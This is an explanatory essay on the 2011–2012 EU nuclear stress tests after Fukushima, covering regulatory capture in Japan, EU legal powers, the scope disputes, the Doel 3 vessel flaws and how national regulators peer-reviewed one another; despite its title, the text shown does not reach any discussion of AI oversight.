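# The EU nuclear stress tests after Fukushima: how national regulators reviewed one another, and whether AI oversight could do the same

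## What were the EU nuclear stress tests, and who was responsible for nuclear safety in Europe?

The EU nuclear stress tests reassessed how well Europe's nuclear power plants would withstand extreme events such as earthquakes and floods. Seventeen countries carried them out in 2011 and 2012, after the accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan. The companies that run the plants examined them first, each country's nuclear regulator checked the companies' work, and teams drawn mostly from other countries' regulators then examined the regulator's review. The Stress Test Peer Review Board, which managed that last stage, described it in *Stress tests performed on European nuclear power plants* (2012) as the first multilateral exercise of this kind to cover every EU country with operating plants. The name recalled the stress tests of Europe's banks. In *The Nuclear Safety Framework in the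 European Union after Fukushima* (2014), the Belgian jurist Franklin Dehousse called that parallel worrying, given the state the banks were in.

### What failed at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a very large earthquake off Japan's Pacific coast and the tsunami that followed struck the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps decaying, so staff must keep water flowing over the fuel long afterwards. Most of the pumps and instruments they use need electricity, and several reactors lost their alternating-current supply at once. Staff had to improvise. At Unit 3, they switched off a cooling pump before they had another way of injecting water ready, and the reactor received no water for more than six hours. Fuel melted in three reactors, and explosions damaged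 reactor buildings. Japan rated the accident at Level 7, the top of the international scale.

That account of Unit 3 comes from the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations (2012), in the *Executive Summary of the Final Report*. Japan's cabinet set up the committee in May 2011, and it interviewed 772 people. The committee compared Dai-ichi with TEPCO's sister plant, Fukushima Dai-ni, where staff checked that each new means of injecting water worked before they stopped using the old one. It acknowledged that the comparison somewhat favours Dai-ni, which still had power from outside. More generally, the committee found that TEPCO had not prepared adequately for a tsunami larger than the one the plant was designed for. It traced this to a "myth of safety", shared by the company and the government, that a severe accident could never happen in Japan.

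### An invented plant behind a flood wall

An example makes the engineers' vocabulary easier to follow. The plant below is imaginary, and so are all its numbers.

Suppose a reactor stands beside a river. Before it was licensed, the regulator and the owner agreed on the worst flood the plant must survive, one that rises 6 metres above the normal river level. This flood is the plant's *design basis*. Hydrologists estimate that the river reaches that height once in 10,000 years on average, which is the flood's *return period*. The flood could still come in any year, with a chance of 1 in 10,000, so the chance of at least one over 40 years of operation is 1 − 0.9999^40, or about 0.4%. For a hundred such plants on separate rivers, the chance that at least one has its 10,000-year flood within 40 years is 1 − 0.9999^4000, or about 33%.

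The 10,000-year estimate is shaky because nobody has measured the river for more than a century or two. Japan had the same problem. The Investigation Committee noted that earthquake and tsunami forecasters had relied on the few events with detailed records and left out rarer ones that appear only in old documents.

The owner of the imaginary plant built a wall 6.5 metres high, which gives the plant half a metre of *margin* beyond its design basis. Four diesel generators in a basement behind the wall start if the grid fails. A flood of 6.4 metres leaves the plant dry, but a flood twenty centimetres higher pours over the wall, fills the basement and stops all four generators. Engineers call such a sudden, large loss of safety a *cliff-edge effect*. If the flood has also brought down the power lines, the plant is in *station blackout*, with no alternating current from any source. Batteries power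 the instruments for, say, eight hours. After that the staff can no longer read them, and unless they restore cooling, the water around the fuel boils away.

An inspector who checks this plant against its licence will find nothing wrong, since the wall is higher than the design basis. The stress tests assessed how high the water could rise before the plant lost a vital function, and how long the staff would then have to act. This kind of assessment can reveal cheap remedies. A fifth generator on a hillside, 12 metres up, with its own protected cables, would raise the cliff edge from 6.5 metres to 12 without any change to the wall.

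### Japan's regulator and regulatory capture

The owner is responsible for the wall, and the regulator checks it. Japan's regulator in 2011 was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), created ten years earlier inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In June 2011 the Japanese government acknowledged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, that NISA's lack of independence from the ministry had hampered a quick response to the disaster.

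Worse failings came to light over the following months. Two electricity companies, Chubu and Shikoku, admitted to following NISA's instructions to line up people to attend public symposiums and ask prearranged questions in favour of nuclear power. The *Mainichi* newspaper obtained documents showing that a separate safety body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, had copied an inspection manual almost entirely, including its errors, from the manufacturer of the fuel it was inspecting.

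*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees. NISA's place in the ministry was a conflict of interest, which makes capture more likely but does not prove it. The symposiums are better evidence, because the regulator helped build support for the companies it was supposed to police.

The Investigation Committee reached a milder verdict. It found it difficult to say that NISA had sufficiently fulfilled its role, citing, among other reasons, its small staff, heavy domestic paperwork and weak contacts abroad. NISA's officials had known that they needed to review Japan's rules against IAEA standards, but mostly had not done so. NISA may have been captured, overstretched, or both. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because in either case nobody challenges the operator. The committee wanted the next regulator to deal more actively with its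 counterparts in other countries. Japan abolished NISA in September 2012 and replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, under the environment ministry.

### Who held which power in Europe

Europe had no single nuclear regulator. The European Commission, the EU's executive, stated in its *interim report on the comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests")* (2011) that the EU had no common safety standards or criteria for nuclear plants. The EU did have a common law on nuclear safety, the Nuclear Safety Directive, which the member states' ministers had adopted unanimously in 2009, but it largely repeated international principles that their countries had already accepted.

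Under Article 6 of that directive, the *operator* (the company licensed to run a plant) has prime responsibility for the plant's safety and cannot delegate that responsibility. The *national regulator* supervises the operator. Each state must have a system for licensing plants and must ban operation without a licence. Enforcement powers include suspending a plant's operation and revoking its licence. Article 5 addresses the weakness exposed in Japan by obliging governments to keep the regulator separate from any body concerned with nuclear energy or electricity production, and to give it enough legal power, money and staff.

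These rules were weaker than they sound. Member states had to write them into national law by 22 July 2011, in the middle of the stress tests, and twelve missed the deadline, including Belgium, Slovakia and the United Kingdom, which all had working reactors. After the tests, the European Commission (2012), in *comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants*, called the provisions on regulators' independence minimal and said they would not necessarily stop a government from placing a regulator's duties directly inside a ministry.

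The Commission can propose nuclear safety law under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, the separate treaty on civil nuclear energy, but it cannot license a plant, rule on whether one is safe, or close one. As Dehousse explains, the European Court of Justice found in 2002 that the treaty gives Euratom no power to authorise the building or running of plants, though Euratom may pass laws setting up an authorisation system for the member states to apply.

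In 2003 the Commission proposed common safety standards for existing plants and a corps of European inspectors to check that operators met them. National authorities and the industry resisted, a softened version in 2004 also failed, and the Commission started again in 2008. The directive adopted in 2009 relied on self-assessment and peer review instead of inspectors. At least every ten years, each state must assess its own regulator and legal framework and invite foreign experts to review relevant parts of them. The preamble describes these reviews as advice "rather than control or judgment".

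Peer review therefore entered EU nuclear law as a substitute for stronger oversight that the member states had refused. Dehousse traces the idea to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, the main international treaty on the subject. Its drafters, writing after Chernobyl, trusted self-interest and peer pressure among states to do more for safety than outside control. He thinks Fukushima exposed the limits of that approach, and he seems right, since Japan was under the same convention and still had a regulator as weak as NISA. The practical case for peer review is that European governments were, and still are, deeply divided over nuclear power, and it was the most they would all accept.

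Two groups of regulators were already in place to do the work, though neither can give orders to plant operators. The Commission created the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) in 2007, and its members are the national regulators and the Commission. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) dates from 1999 and is the regulators' own organisation. It brings together the heads of the authorities in Switzerland and in the EU countries with nuclear plants, and it publishes safety reference levels, a shared list of what its members expect of a reactor.

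### The mandate of March 2011

The EU's energy ministers held an emergency meeting on 21 March, ten days after the tsunami. The record of the Council of the EU (2011), the body in which they meet, mentions a "shared willingness" to define a stress test and welcomes the voluntary checks that some regulators and companies had already begun. *Ministers authorise nuclear 'stress tests'* (World Nuclear News, 2011) reports that Günter Oettinger, the energy commissioner, warned that some plants might not pass.

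On 24 and 25 March the European Council, made up of the heads of state or government, mandated the tests. The *European Council conclusions on nuclear situation in Japan* (2011) open with a reminder that each member state chooses its own mix of energy sources. The leaders called for a safety review of all EU nuclear plants. They invited ENSREG and the Commission to work out the scope of the tests, drawing on WENRA's expertise, and left the assessments to independent national authorities and to peer review. They wanted the results and any measures that followed made public. The Commission was to report first findings by the end of the year, invite neighbouring countries to join, and review the EU's nuclear safety law.

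Nicolas Sarkozy, then president of France, told reporters at the end of the summit that a reactor would close if it failed. Spillmann (2011), in the news agency report *EU fixes post-Japan nuclear safety overhaul*, noted that 34 of France's 58 reactors were more than 30 years old. But the mandate set no pass mark and gave nobody new power to shut down reactors. Only the operator or the French authorities could close a French reactor. Participation was also voluntary, and the European Commission later asked readers to remember that legal responsibility remained with the member states when considering any of its conclusions.

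WENRA drafted a specification for the tests in April 2011, and ENSREG and the Commission agreed on it in May. The tests then ran in three steps. From June, the operators assessed their own plants against the specification and proposed improvements, with final reports due on 31 October. The national regulators then reviewed those reports, imposed further requirements where they saw fit, and each submitted a national report by 31 December. From January to April 2012, peer reviewers examined the national reports and visited every participating country. A separate group of national experts dealt with sabotage and terrorism.

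### Seventeen countries and 165 reactors

Fourteen of the participants were EU members with operating plants: eight in western and northern Europe (France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland) and six in central and eastern Europe (Slovenia, Slovakia, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Romania and Bulgaria). Lithuania, the fifteenth, had closed the last reactor at its Ignalina plant in 2009, as it had promised when it joined the EU, but the site still held operating licences and a large stock of spent fuel. Switzerland and Ukraine took part as neighbours. The European Commission also counted Croatia as a full participant, though Croatia has no plant on its territory and received no country report of its own. Armenia, Belarus and Turkey agreed to use the same method on later timetables, and ENSREG now publishes their reports beside the others.

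Reactor counts differ from document to document, mainly because plants closed while the tests were under way. World Nuclear News and Dehousse both give 143 reactors in the EU at the launch. The Stress Test Peer Review Board wrote of "over 140". In October 2012 the European Commission gave the fullest breakdown:

| Reactors covered by the stress tests | Number |
|---|---|
| Operating in the EU in October 2012 | 132 |
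| In the EU, phased out after the tests began | 13 |
| Ukraine | 15 |
| Switzerland | 5 |
| Total | 165 |

The first two rows add up to 145, two more than the 143 reported at the launch, and the Commission does not explain the difference. Ignalina's two closed reactors would account for it, but that is a guess, and both had stopped operating before 2011. The national regulators concluded from the stress tests that no plant in Europe had to shut down for technical reasons, so the 13 closures should not be read as failed tests.

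## What did the tests ask of plants, and what was left out?

WENRA, and later ENSREG, defined a stress test as a targeted reassessment of a plant's safety margins in light of Fukushima. Operators had to assess their plants as they stood on 30 June 2011, assuming that each line of defence failed in turn, however unlikely that was. Engineers call this approach *deterministic*.

WENRA set out most of the questions in its April draft, *"Stress tests" specifications* (2011). Belgium's Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC) adapted them for Belgian operators in *"Belgian Stress tests" specifications* (2011), dated 17 May, and added some topics that the EU did not require. Both told operators to assume the least favourable operating state that the licence allowed. WENRA also told them to assume that the disaster hit all the site's reactors and spent fuel pools (basins of water where used fuel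 cools) at once, as at Fukushima. FANC required this only where a shared failure was a reasonable assumption.

### Three topics

The tests began with extreme natural events: earthquakes, floods from any source, and very bad weather. For each earthquake and flood hazard, the operator had to state the design basis, the return period behind it and the reasons for choosing it. The operator also had to list the equipment meant to survive, report any known departure from the licence, and estimate how severe the event could become before fuel damage was unavoidable. Indirect damage had to be considered too, such as a pipe that breaks in an earthquake and floods a room, or a dam that fails upstream.

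The next part of the tests covered **loss of power and cooling**. Operators had to assume that the grid failed, then the ordinary backup generators, then any other backup source. They did the same for the *ultimate heat sink*, the river, sea or other medium that carries away the reactor's heat, and then combined that loss with a blackout. For each stage, they had to state how long it would take for fuel damage to begin and whether they had people competent to make emergency connections. FANC told Belgian operators to assume that no heavy equipment could reach the site for 72 hours, and no light portable equipment for the first 24.

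The cause of the power loss did not matter. WENRA pointed out that the answers would therefore also apply if a grid disturbance or a malicious act had caused it. The Commission later relied on that point when critics asked about aircraft crashes.

**Severe accident management** covered what staff would do once cooling had failed. Operators described the measures they would take before and after the fuel was damaged, and after the reactor vessel had failed. They had to explain how they would protect the *containment*, the sealed structure around the reactor, from excess pressure and from explosions of the hydrogen that overheated fuel cladding produces. WENRA and FANC asked them to judge these measures under conditions like those in Japan, with wrecked roads and communications, high radiation, failing instruments and trouble at neighbouring reactors.

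Operators had little time for new engineering studies, so they could use engineering judgement where no study existed. They had to label each supporting document as validated by the regulator during licensing, checked only through the company's own quality process, or neither. The common questions also didn't set a method. According to a Commission text reproduced by EU Monitor, each country and its regulator decide which methods to use.

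### Raising the water in steps

ENSREG wanted operators to examine what would happen if a flood exceeded the plant's design basis. According to the Stress Test Peer Review Board, the operator raises the assumed flood level in increments, looks for cliff edges and proposes improvements that would remove them.

The imaginary riverside plant from the previous section, with its 6-metre design basis and 6.5-metre wall, can serve again with a few more invented details. The switchyard that connects it to the grid stands outside the wall, at 6.2 metres. The four diesel generators in the basement have fuel for seven days. A pump driven by the reactor's own steam can keep water on the fuel without them, but only while the batteries last, which is eight hours. The floor of the pump's room is at 7.4 metres. The engineers raise the water by 25 centimetres at a time:

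| Assumed flood (invented) | What has failed | What still works | Time before fuel damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.00 m, the design basis | Nothing | Everything | No limit |
| 6.25 and 6.50 m | Grid connection | Diesel generators | More than 7 days |
| 6.75, 7.00 and 7.25 m | Grid and diesel generators | Steam-driven pump, batteries | About 11 hours |
| 7.50 m | Grid, diesel generators and steam-driven pump | Batteries | About 2 hours |

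The 11 hours are the eight hours of battery life plus three hours for the water to boil away. If the steam-driven pump fails at the start, the staff have only two hours, because fuel gives off more heat just after shutdown.

The plant has two cliff edges, at 6.5 and 7.4 metres. An operator who reported only the half-metre margin before the first would miss the second. Suppose the engineers propose watertight basement doors strong enough for an 8-metre flood. They then find that the generators draw their air through an opening at 7.1 metres, so the doors alone would raise the first cliff edge by only 60 centimetres. If the opening were raised as well, the generators would keep running through every step in the table.

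The remedies in the real reports were similarly modest. The Board mentions raised openings into protected rooms, temporary flood barriers and sealed rooms for safety equipment. It accepted that a site could skip the exercise if local geography made such a flood practically impossible. Only a few countries followed the method, and the wording of the instructions may be part of the reason. WENRA and FANC both asked what level of flooding the plant could withstand, which equipment would flood first and where the cliff edges lay, but neither spelled out the steps.

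### The quarrel over terrorism and aircraft

WENRA had limited the initial events to natural ones, and the argument over that limit lasted most of May 2011. Oettinger, the energy commissioner, wanted the tests to include human factors, cyber attacks and plane crashes. On 10 May he told the European Parliament that he would refuse to approve "softer stress tests". In *Nuclear stress tests* (2011), a press release from the Parliament's Greens/EFA group, Rebecca Harms warned him not to let the tests become a fig leaf for the industry. Her colleague Claude Turmes wanted the tests to cover ageing components and outdated designs too.

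ENSREG and the Commission met on 12 May, but the meeting ended after about six hours without a decision. World Nuclear News' *European stress tests still to be finalised* (2011) reported that the cause was apparently disagreement over man-made events. Thomson (2011), in *EU nuclear safety testing row in meltdown* for the news agency AFP, blamed the nuclear lobby in France and Britain, which together had more than half of the EU's reactors. Another Green member, Yannick Jadot, had already made the same accusation in AFP's *EU nuclear safety sweep accused of soft-pedalling* (2011).

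The evidence for French and British resistance is fair but not complete. Thomson relied mainly on unnamed diplomats and officials, and the Greens were campaigning against nuclear power. One diplomat did explain the British position, saying that designers already considered plane crashes when they built reactors and that Britain, for reasons of national security, would not let EU authorities manage future testing. André-Claude Lacoste, head of the French regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), spoke on the record. Asked about the chances of a compromise as the talks began, he said, "Not at all, not today." ASN had a practical reason to resist a late change. On 5 May, ASN (2011) had already ordered French operators to base their assessments on WENRA's draft, with the first reports due by 15 September.

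The agreement came on 25 May, and the parties gave incompatible accounts of it. The European Commission's press release *After Fukushima* (2011) announced comprehensive tests that would cover natural and man-made hazards, including the effects of airplane crashes and terrorist attacks. ASN (2011) wrote in a notice that the Commission had "rallied" to the regulators' position, and that the main additions to WENRA's text were a timetable, peer review and transparency. The trade publication World Nuclear News ran the story under the headline *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'*. In a second Greens/EFA release, Harms called the proposed working group on terrorism a face-saving exercise.

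ASN and the trade press were more accurate. ENSREG had said that security threats, in which it included aircraft crashes, were outside its mandate, and had proposed that the Council set up a separate group for them. By October 2012 the Commission had conceded that the checks did not include resistance to terrorist attacks, answering "No" to that question in a Q&A republished as EUbusiness' *Nuclear stress tests* (2012).

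Without waiting for the Council, Belgium's regulator, FANC, required the country's nuclear operators to examine an aircraft crash, including the type and speed of the aircraft and the worst place it could hit. They also had to examine explosions, toxic gas and attacks on computer systems. National regulators could therefore ask about these threats, but the EU agreement did not require them to.

### The security track

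The Council set up its Ad Hoc Group on Nuclear Security in July 2011. Security experts from the member states met from September 2011 to May 2012 under the Polish and then the Danish presidency, with the Commission closely involved. They did not look at individual plants. According to the European Commission, they compared methods of protection to assess nuclear security in the EU as a whole, and based their list of good practices mostly on existing IAEA guidance.

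The security track was much weaker than the safety track, in which every operator had to report on every site. It was also less open. ENSREG published the national safety reports and held public meetings, while the security group had released no report by the time of ENSREG's second public meeting in May 2012. The group's report came out later, but it did not show how any particular plant would fare in an attack, because the group had never examined that.

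Neither track fully covered aircraft crashes. In October 2012 the Commission maintained that the ENSREG specification covered their effects on safety, though its question-and-answer document said only that the tests had assessed them "indirectly". Operators had to analyse a station blackout from any cause, so their analysis applied to a crash that cut the power lines and destroyed the generators. But the common questions did not deal with a crash that broke through the reactor building or set it alight with burning fuel.

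A Commission seminar on aircraft impacts in September 2012 showed significant differences between countries. Designers of new reactors must ensure that nothing escapes the containment after a large aircraft hits it, but no such common requirement applied to existing plants. Participants still wanted to keep safety and security apart, because different authorities were responsible for them and could disclose different amounts to the public.

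### What the critics found missing

*The European "Stress test" for Nuclear Power Plants* (Renneberg, Becker and Neumann, 2011), a study for the Greens in the European Parliament, begins with how the aim of the tests changed. The heads of government had asked for a comprehensive risk assessment, and ENSREG turned it into a reassessment of safety margins. The study compares this to checking whether a ship has enough lifeboats and life vests without asking how likely it is to sink.

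Its most damaging criticism was that the specification had no assessment criteria. An operator had to justify its design-basis earthquake, for example, but ENSREG did not say how to calculate one or how much uncertainty to allow for. Nor did anyone define how robust a plant had to be before it could count as robust, or how weak before it had to close. ENSREG could easily have seen an alternative. On 14 May 2011, the day after its declaration, Germany's Reactor Safety Commission published a graded scale. For earthquakes it worked as follows:

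- **Basic level:** the plant is safe in an earthquake with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000.
- **Level 1:** it is safe in an earthquake one degree of intensity stronger, with the staff's emergency measures counted.
- **Level 2:** it is safe in an earthquake two degrees stronger, again with emergency measures counted.
- **Level 3:** it is safe in an earthquake two degrees stronger without any emergency measures.

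A scale like this would have let readers compare plants, but European regulators would first have had to agree on the basic level, and their governments had refused common standards for years. With a simple pass mark of half a metre of margin over the design flood, the imaginary plant would have passed, and nobody would have looked for the air intake. Regulators could have combined the stepwise method with a graded scale, and the critics were right that without any scale, governments could not tell from the results which reactors to close.

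Renneberg and colleagues also doubted that anyone could check the work in time. Regulators had one month for the operators' first reports and two more for the final reports, while a full periodic safety review in Germany took from two to five years or more. Renneberg and colleagues questioned the independence of the reviewers as well, most of whom came from the authorities that had licensed the plants.

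After the national reports came out, Wenisch and Becker (2012) repeated much of this in *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants*, written for Greenpeace. Oda Becker worked on both studies, so they are not independent. The Greenpeace study covered 30 reactors with an average age of 28 years, and its strongest criticism was that the stress tests neglected ageing. Neutrons from the core slowly make the steel of a reactor vessel more brittle, and pipes and welds crack under changing heat and load. Such damage makes an accident harder to control, but the tests assumed the equipment was in good condition. The study found that they also neglected design faults.

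Some operators also made the scenarios easier than they should have been. Wenisch and Becker cite the Czech national report, whose blackout analysis assumed that no earthquake, fire or flood had just occurred and that every other system still worked. At Fukushima, the earthquake and tsunami caused the blackout.

The tests also left out emergency plans for people living near the plants. WENRA's draft excluded fire brigades, police and health services. The Commission later counted 47 EU plants, with 111 reactors in total, that each had more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres. Off-site emergency plans were one of the main demands at the public meetings. The Peer Review Board acknowledged the demand but said the subject was outside its mandate, and the Commission ordered a study, due by the end of 2013. Nuclear regulators left evacuation out of a fast exercise because responsibility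 for it lies with many national, regional and local bodies.

### The regulators' reasons

WENRA had explained the narrow scope in April, before either study appeared. National authorities had already dealt with other safety issues in other reviews, and they had assessed the normal safety systems when they licensed the plants. The stress tests were an additional check on what happens when those systems fail. The text ENSREG agreed in May was slightly closer to what the critics wanted. WENRA had written that the tests would not reassess the performance of the safety systems, but the May text required operators to re-examine at least the assumptions about it.

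The tests were also narrow because they had to be done quickly. The Peer Review Board accepted differences in approach because of what it called a "deliberately compressed timescale". It thought a full reassessment belonged in the periodic safety review, and it recommended that regulators re-evaluate natural hazards at least every ten years. Even Renneberg and colleagues acknowledged that the narrow test could produce new findings, since ordinary safety reviews had not looked at cliff edges or at how many hours would remain before fuel damage.

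A narrow, fast test makes sense on top of good routine supervision, but the dispute is mainly about whether the routine supervision was good. NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator at the time, had also licensed and inspected its plants, and the Fukushima accident had shown how little protection that could give. The European regulators asked the public to trust their routine supervision, and the stress tests could not show whether it deserved that trust.

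### Doel 3

Doel 3, a Belgian reactor near Antwerp that had been running since 1982, soon became relevant to both arguments. On 25 April 2012 the Peer Review Board completed its report, having found no indication that any reviewed plant failed to comply with its licensing basis. That summer, during a planned shutdown, an ultrasonic inspection found thousands of flaws in Doel 3's pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the fuel and cooling water. The Belgian regulator announced the finding in August and concluded that the most likely cause was hydrogen trapped in the steel during forging.

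The stress test could not have found the flaws in the vessel steel. FANC had asked operators to report known deviations from the licence that were relevant to earthquakes and floods, and nobody knew about these flaws. Belgium went further than the EU required by adding questions about aircraft crashes and cyber attacks, but the condition of the vessel steel was still outside the scope. The vessel matters more than almost any item the tests covered, because if it breaks, the backup pumps and generators may not be able to keep water on the fuel.

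That supports the critics only in part. The flaws dated from manufacture, so they were not a case of ageing, although decades of neutron radiation could make their effect worse. A longer questionnaire would not have revealed them, because the stress tests were mostly calculation and document review, and only a new measurement of the steel could find them. That measurement came from an inspection under the ordinary regime, which fits the regulators' argument.

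However, the case also reflects poorly on the ordinary regime. The flaws had been in the vessel for 30 years, and the inspectors in 2012 were looking for a different kind of defect, cracks just beneath the vessel's inner lining. Electrabel, the operator, restarted the reactor in 2013, shut it again in March 2014 after tests on irradiated steel gave worse results than expected, and received permission to restart only in November 2015. Settling one question about one reactor's steel took more than three years, which supports what Renneberg and colleagues had said about the time a sound judgement needs. A separate EU-wide review of how countries manage reactor ageing came later.

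## How did the regulators review one another, and how independent were the reviewers?

By the end of December 2011, each of the 17 national regulators had checked its operators' reports and written a national report. The EU's leaders had asked for peer review to make the results more credible, so from January to April 2012 experts from other countries and the Commission examined the regulators' work. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, judged that the exercise evaluated regulators as much as power plants. WISE's *Status of stress tests nuclear power plants in EU*, written for campaigners against nuclear power while the tests were under way, called it something very new in a field that belonged to national governments alone.

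### The Board and its eighty reviewers

The original plan was for small touring teams. According to the instructions that FANC gave Belgian operators in May 2011, each team would have seven members. The same two members would sit on every team to keep the judgements consistent, and the country under review would have to approve the team's members. EUbusiness (2011) described the same plan in a guide to the tests and said each team would include one Commission representative.

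ENSREG settled the detailed rules on 11 October. The review that followed had no permanent members. To keep judgements consistent, the reviewers compared all 17 countries topic by topic before visiting any of them.

ENSREG and the Commission put an eight-person Peer Review Board in charge. Philippe Jamet, a commissioner at the French regulator ASN, chaired it, with a Spanish deputy. Petr Krs, vice-president of the Czech regulator, managed the project. The leaders of the three topical teams came from the United Kingdom, Sweden and Slovakia. Andreas Molin of Austria represented the countries without nuclear plants, and the eighth member was a senior manager from the Commission's energy department. Six of the eight therefore came from countries whose reports were under review. Jamet and Krs later led the task force that planned the follow-up, as NucNet's *Ensreg forms task force to study peer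 review proposals* (2012) reported.

Every EU country, Switzerland, Ukraine and the Commission could nominate one expert for each of the three topics, and each decided what qualifications its nominees needed. Most nominees were experienced regulators, and some were scientists or consultants whom regulators had chosen.

The Stress Test Peer Review Board listed 80 reviewers by name in an annex to its report. Of these, 53 came from the 17 countries under review, 13 came from seven other EU countries (Austria, Denmark, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and Poland), and 14 worked for the Commission. There were also 18 observers, four from Japan and the rest from Canada, Croatia, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and the IAEA. The report's summary gives the total as "over 70" reviewers, and the European Commission's *Technical summary on the implementation of comprehensive risk and safety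 assessments* (2012) gives "around 90" experts at the February meetings. The totals may differ because Board members or observers were counted differently.

### From the pilot to the meetings in Luxembourg

The Board first held a rehearsal on 7 and 8 December 2011, when reviewers met at the Commission's offices in Luxembourg to work through one sample report. The United Kingdom, Germany and Finland had each volunteered a draft on one of the three topics. The rehearsal led to some adjustments, and the Board concluded that the timetable was "very ambitious" but achievable.

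The main work began with a desk review from 1 to 20 January 2012. At least three experts read each national report and sent in written questions. The European Commission wrote that all the reviewers had analysed all 17 reports, but the Board, which ran the exercise, said that each expert had read all or some of them.

During the desk review, the reviewers asked 2,014 questions, about a hundred a day. A secretariat at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, grouped the questions and sent them to the countries concerned, which had about two weeks to prepare their answers.

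The reviewers met in Luxembourg for two weeks, starting on Sunday 5 February. They worked in three teams of about 23 people, one each for natural hazards, loss of power and cooling, and severe accident management. Three countries presented their reports each day, so 17 countries needed about six days. Each country had to appear before all three teams and answer the questions it had received in advance, along with any others the reviewers asked on the spot. Reviewers took no part in reviewing their own country's report.

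Each team then discussed the reports until its members agreed on what to write. The teams drafted a report on each topic and sorted the findings by country, which gave every country a draft report and a list of open questions.

Suppose the regulator of the imaginary riverside plant writes that new basement doors will protect the generators against an 8-metre flood, but does not mention that the generators draw their air through an opening at 7.1 metres. In January, a foreign expert asks how high the air intake is. The regulator has to ask the operator, and gives the team the answer in February. The team adds the point to its list of open questions, and the visitors in March ask whether the operator will raise the opening. The final country report then recommends it. If nobody had thought to ask about the air supply in January, the later stages would probably have missed it too, because they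 mostly worked from questions that the reviewers had already raised.

### Four days in each country

Between 11 and 31 March, six teams of eight reviewers visited the 17 countries, spending three or four days in each. Each team had a leader, a rapporteur (the member who drafts the report) and two reviewers for each topic. The Commission supplied the rapporteur and one other member. The Board asked the national regulators to give the teams any information they needed, subject to security clearance. Each team also chose and visited one nuclear plant in each country.

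The teams finished the country reports after these visits. The regulator under review could comment on the draft, but the team decided the final text.

Eight reviewers working for four days could spend 32 person-days on Slovenia's single reactor, but only about half a person-day on each of France's 58. Many French reactors share a design, which helps, and the Board noted that countries with many reactors had usually analysed them by type. But reviewing by type works least well for floods and earthquakes, because those hazards differ from site to site.

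In March the teams visited plants with a total of 43 reactors, about 30% of those in operation. World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight* (2012) reported visits to 34 plant sites, which cannot be right if the teams visited one plant per country, as both the Board and the Commission wrote.

Oettinger, the energy commissioner, wanted more visits before he would report to the EU's leaders. In September 2012, review teams went to eight more sites in six countries. Three of them were in France, and experts visited these three, Chooz, Cattenom and Fessenheim, between 10 and 13 September, according to ASN's *Action plan further to the European stress tests* (2012). All three are close to a border, and the European Commission gave neighbouring countries' concerns as one reason for the visits. Its other reasons were to see more types of reactor and to discuss the improvements under way.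 By the end of September, reviewers had seen every type of reactor operating in Europe.

### Published reports and public meetings

ENSREG published all 17 national reports in English, and most also appeared in the national language. The Board's report followed, with the 17 country reports attached. ENSREG had recommended that operators publish their own reports too, except where this would harm security or other protected interests, and many did. Outsiders had usually seen little of what nuclear regulators and operators wrote to each other, so this was a considerable change.

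The first public meeting took place in Brussels on 17 January 2012, during the desk-based stage of the review. Romania's regulator circulated an invitation, CNCAN's *Public meeting on the stress tests for nuclear power plants*, addressed to regulators, operators, campaign groups, the media and interested members of the public. The meeting was meant to collect suggestions for the peer review. According to the programme on ENSREG's *Public Meeting 17 January, 2012* (2012), the speakers included the nuclear industry's association Foratom, the European trade unions and Jan Haverkamp of Greenpeace. The Board also took written questions online from 1 to 20 January, but people asked far more questions at the meeting.

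In *Questions First EU stress test Public Meeting* (2012), a participant asked Andrej Stritar, ENSREG's chairman, for a yes or no on whether the reviewers would hold plants at least to WENRA's reference levels. The participant also asked what campaign groups could do if both the national regulator and the foreign reviewers missed a violation. Under the Board's arrangements, comments about a particular country or reactor went to that country's own regulator, which in such a case would already have missed the violation.

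The public had some influence. The Board said the January meeting led to changes in the structure of its final report. Participants also said that local events would work better than one large gathering in Brussels. The Board agreed, and sent members to some of the meetings that national regulators organised. Eurasia Review's *Weak Public Debate On Nuclear Stress Tests Fails To Reassure EU Citizens* reports a warning from an earlier conference on the stress tests that weak public participation could damage the credibility of the whole exercise.

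The second meeting, on 8 May, came too late to change the reviewers' conclusions. ENSREG collected comments on the Board's report from 25 April to 6 May but endorsed the report on 26 April. The programme on ENSREG's *Public Meeting 8 May, 2012* (2012) again included the industry and Greenpeace, along with an association of towns that host nuclear plants. Agence Europe's *Oettinger promises draft revised safety rules by end 2012* (2012) reported afterwards that ENSREG expected no change to its conclusions. The Board had chosen the meeting's date so that the Commission could still consider the discussion in its report to the EU's leaders.

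### Regulators marking each other's work

Participants at the January meeting questioned the independence of the review, according to the meeting notes. Renneberg and colleagues had already objected that most reviewers would come from the authorities that had licensed the plants, and would have to ask themselves whether they had done enough. They also thought it obvious that people find it hard to criticise colleagues they know well when the results will be public. They expected the review to catch only glaring deficiencies, because reviewers with so little time would have to take most of the calculations on trust.

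The Greens/EFA group argued that the nuclear lobby had dominated the design of the tests so thoroughly that nobody could guarantee independent results. At the earlier conference, Haverkamp said that some national regulators were not independent of their governments or of the plant operators. If he was right, foreign reviewers could have lacked independence too, because national regulators had supplied most of the reviewers.

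One official reply, given in EUbusiness's guide, was that national regulators are "by definition independent" of governments and industry. That confuses what the law requires with what regulators are like in practice, and Oettinger did not sound convinced either. At the meeting in May 2012, he said nuclear authorities needed the kind of independence that central banks have.

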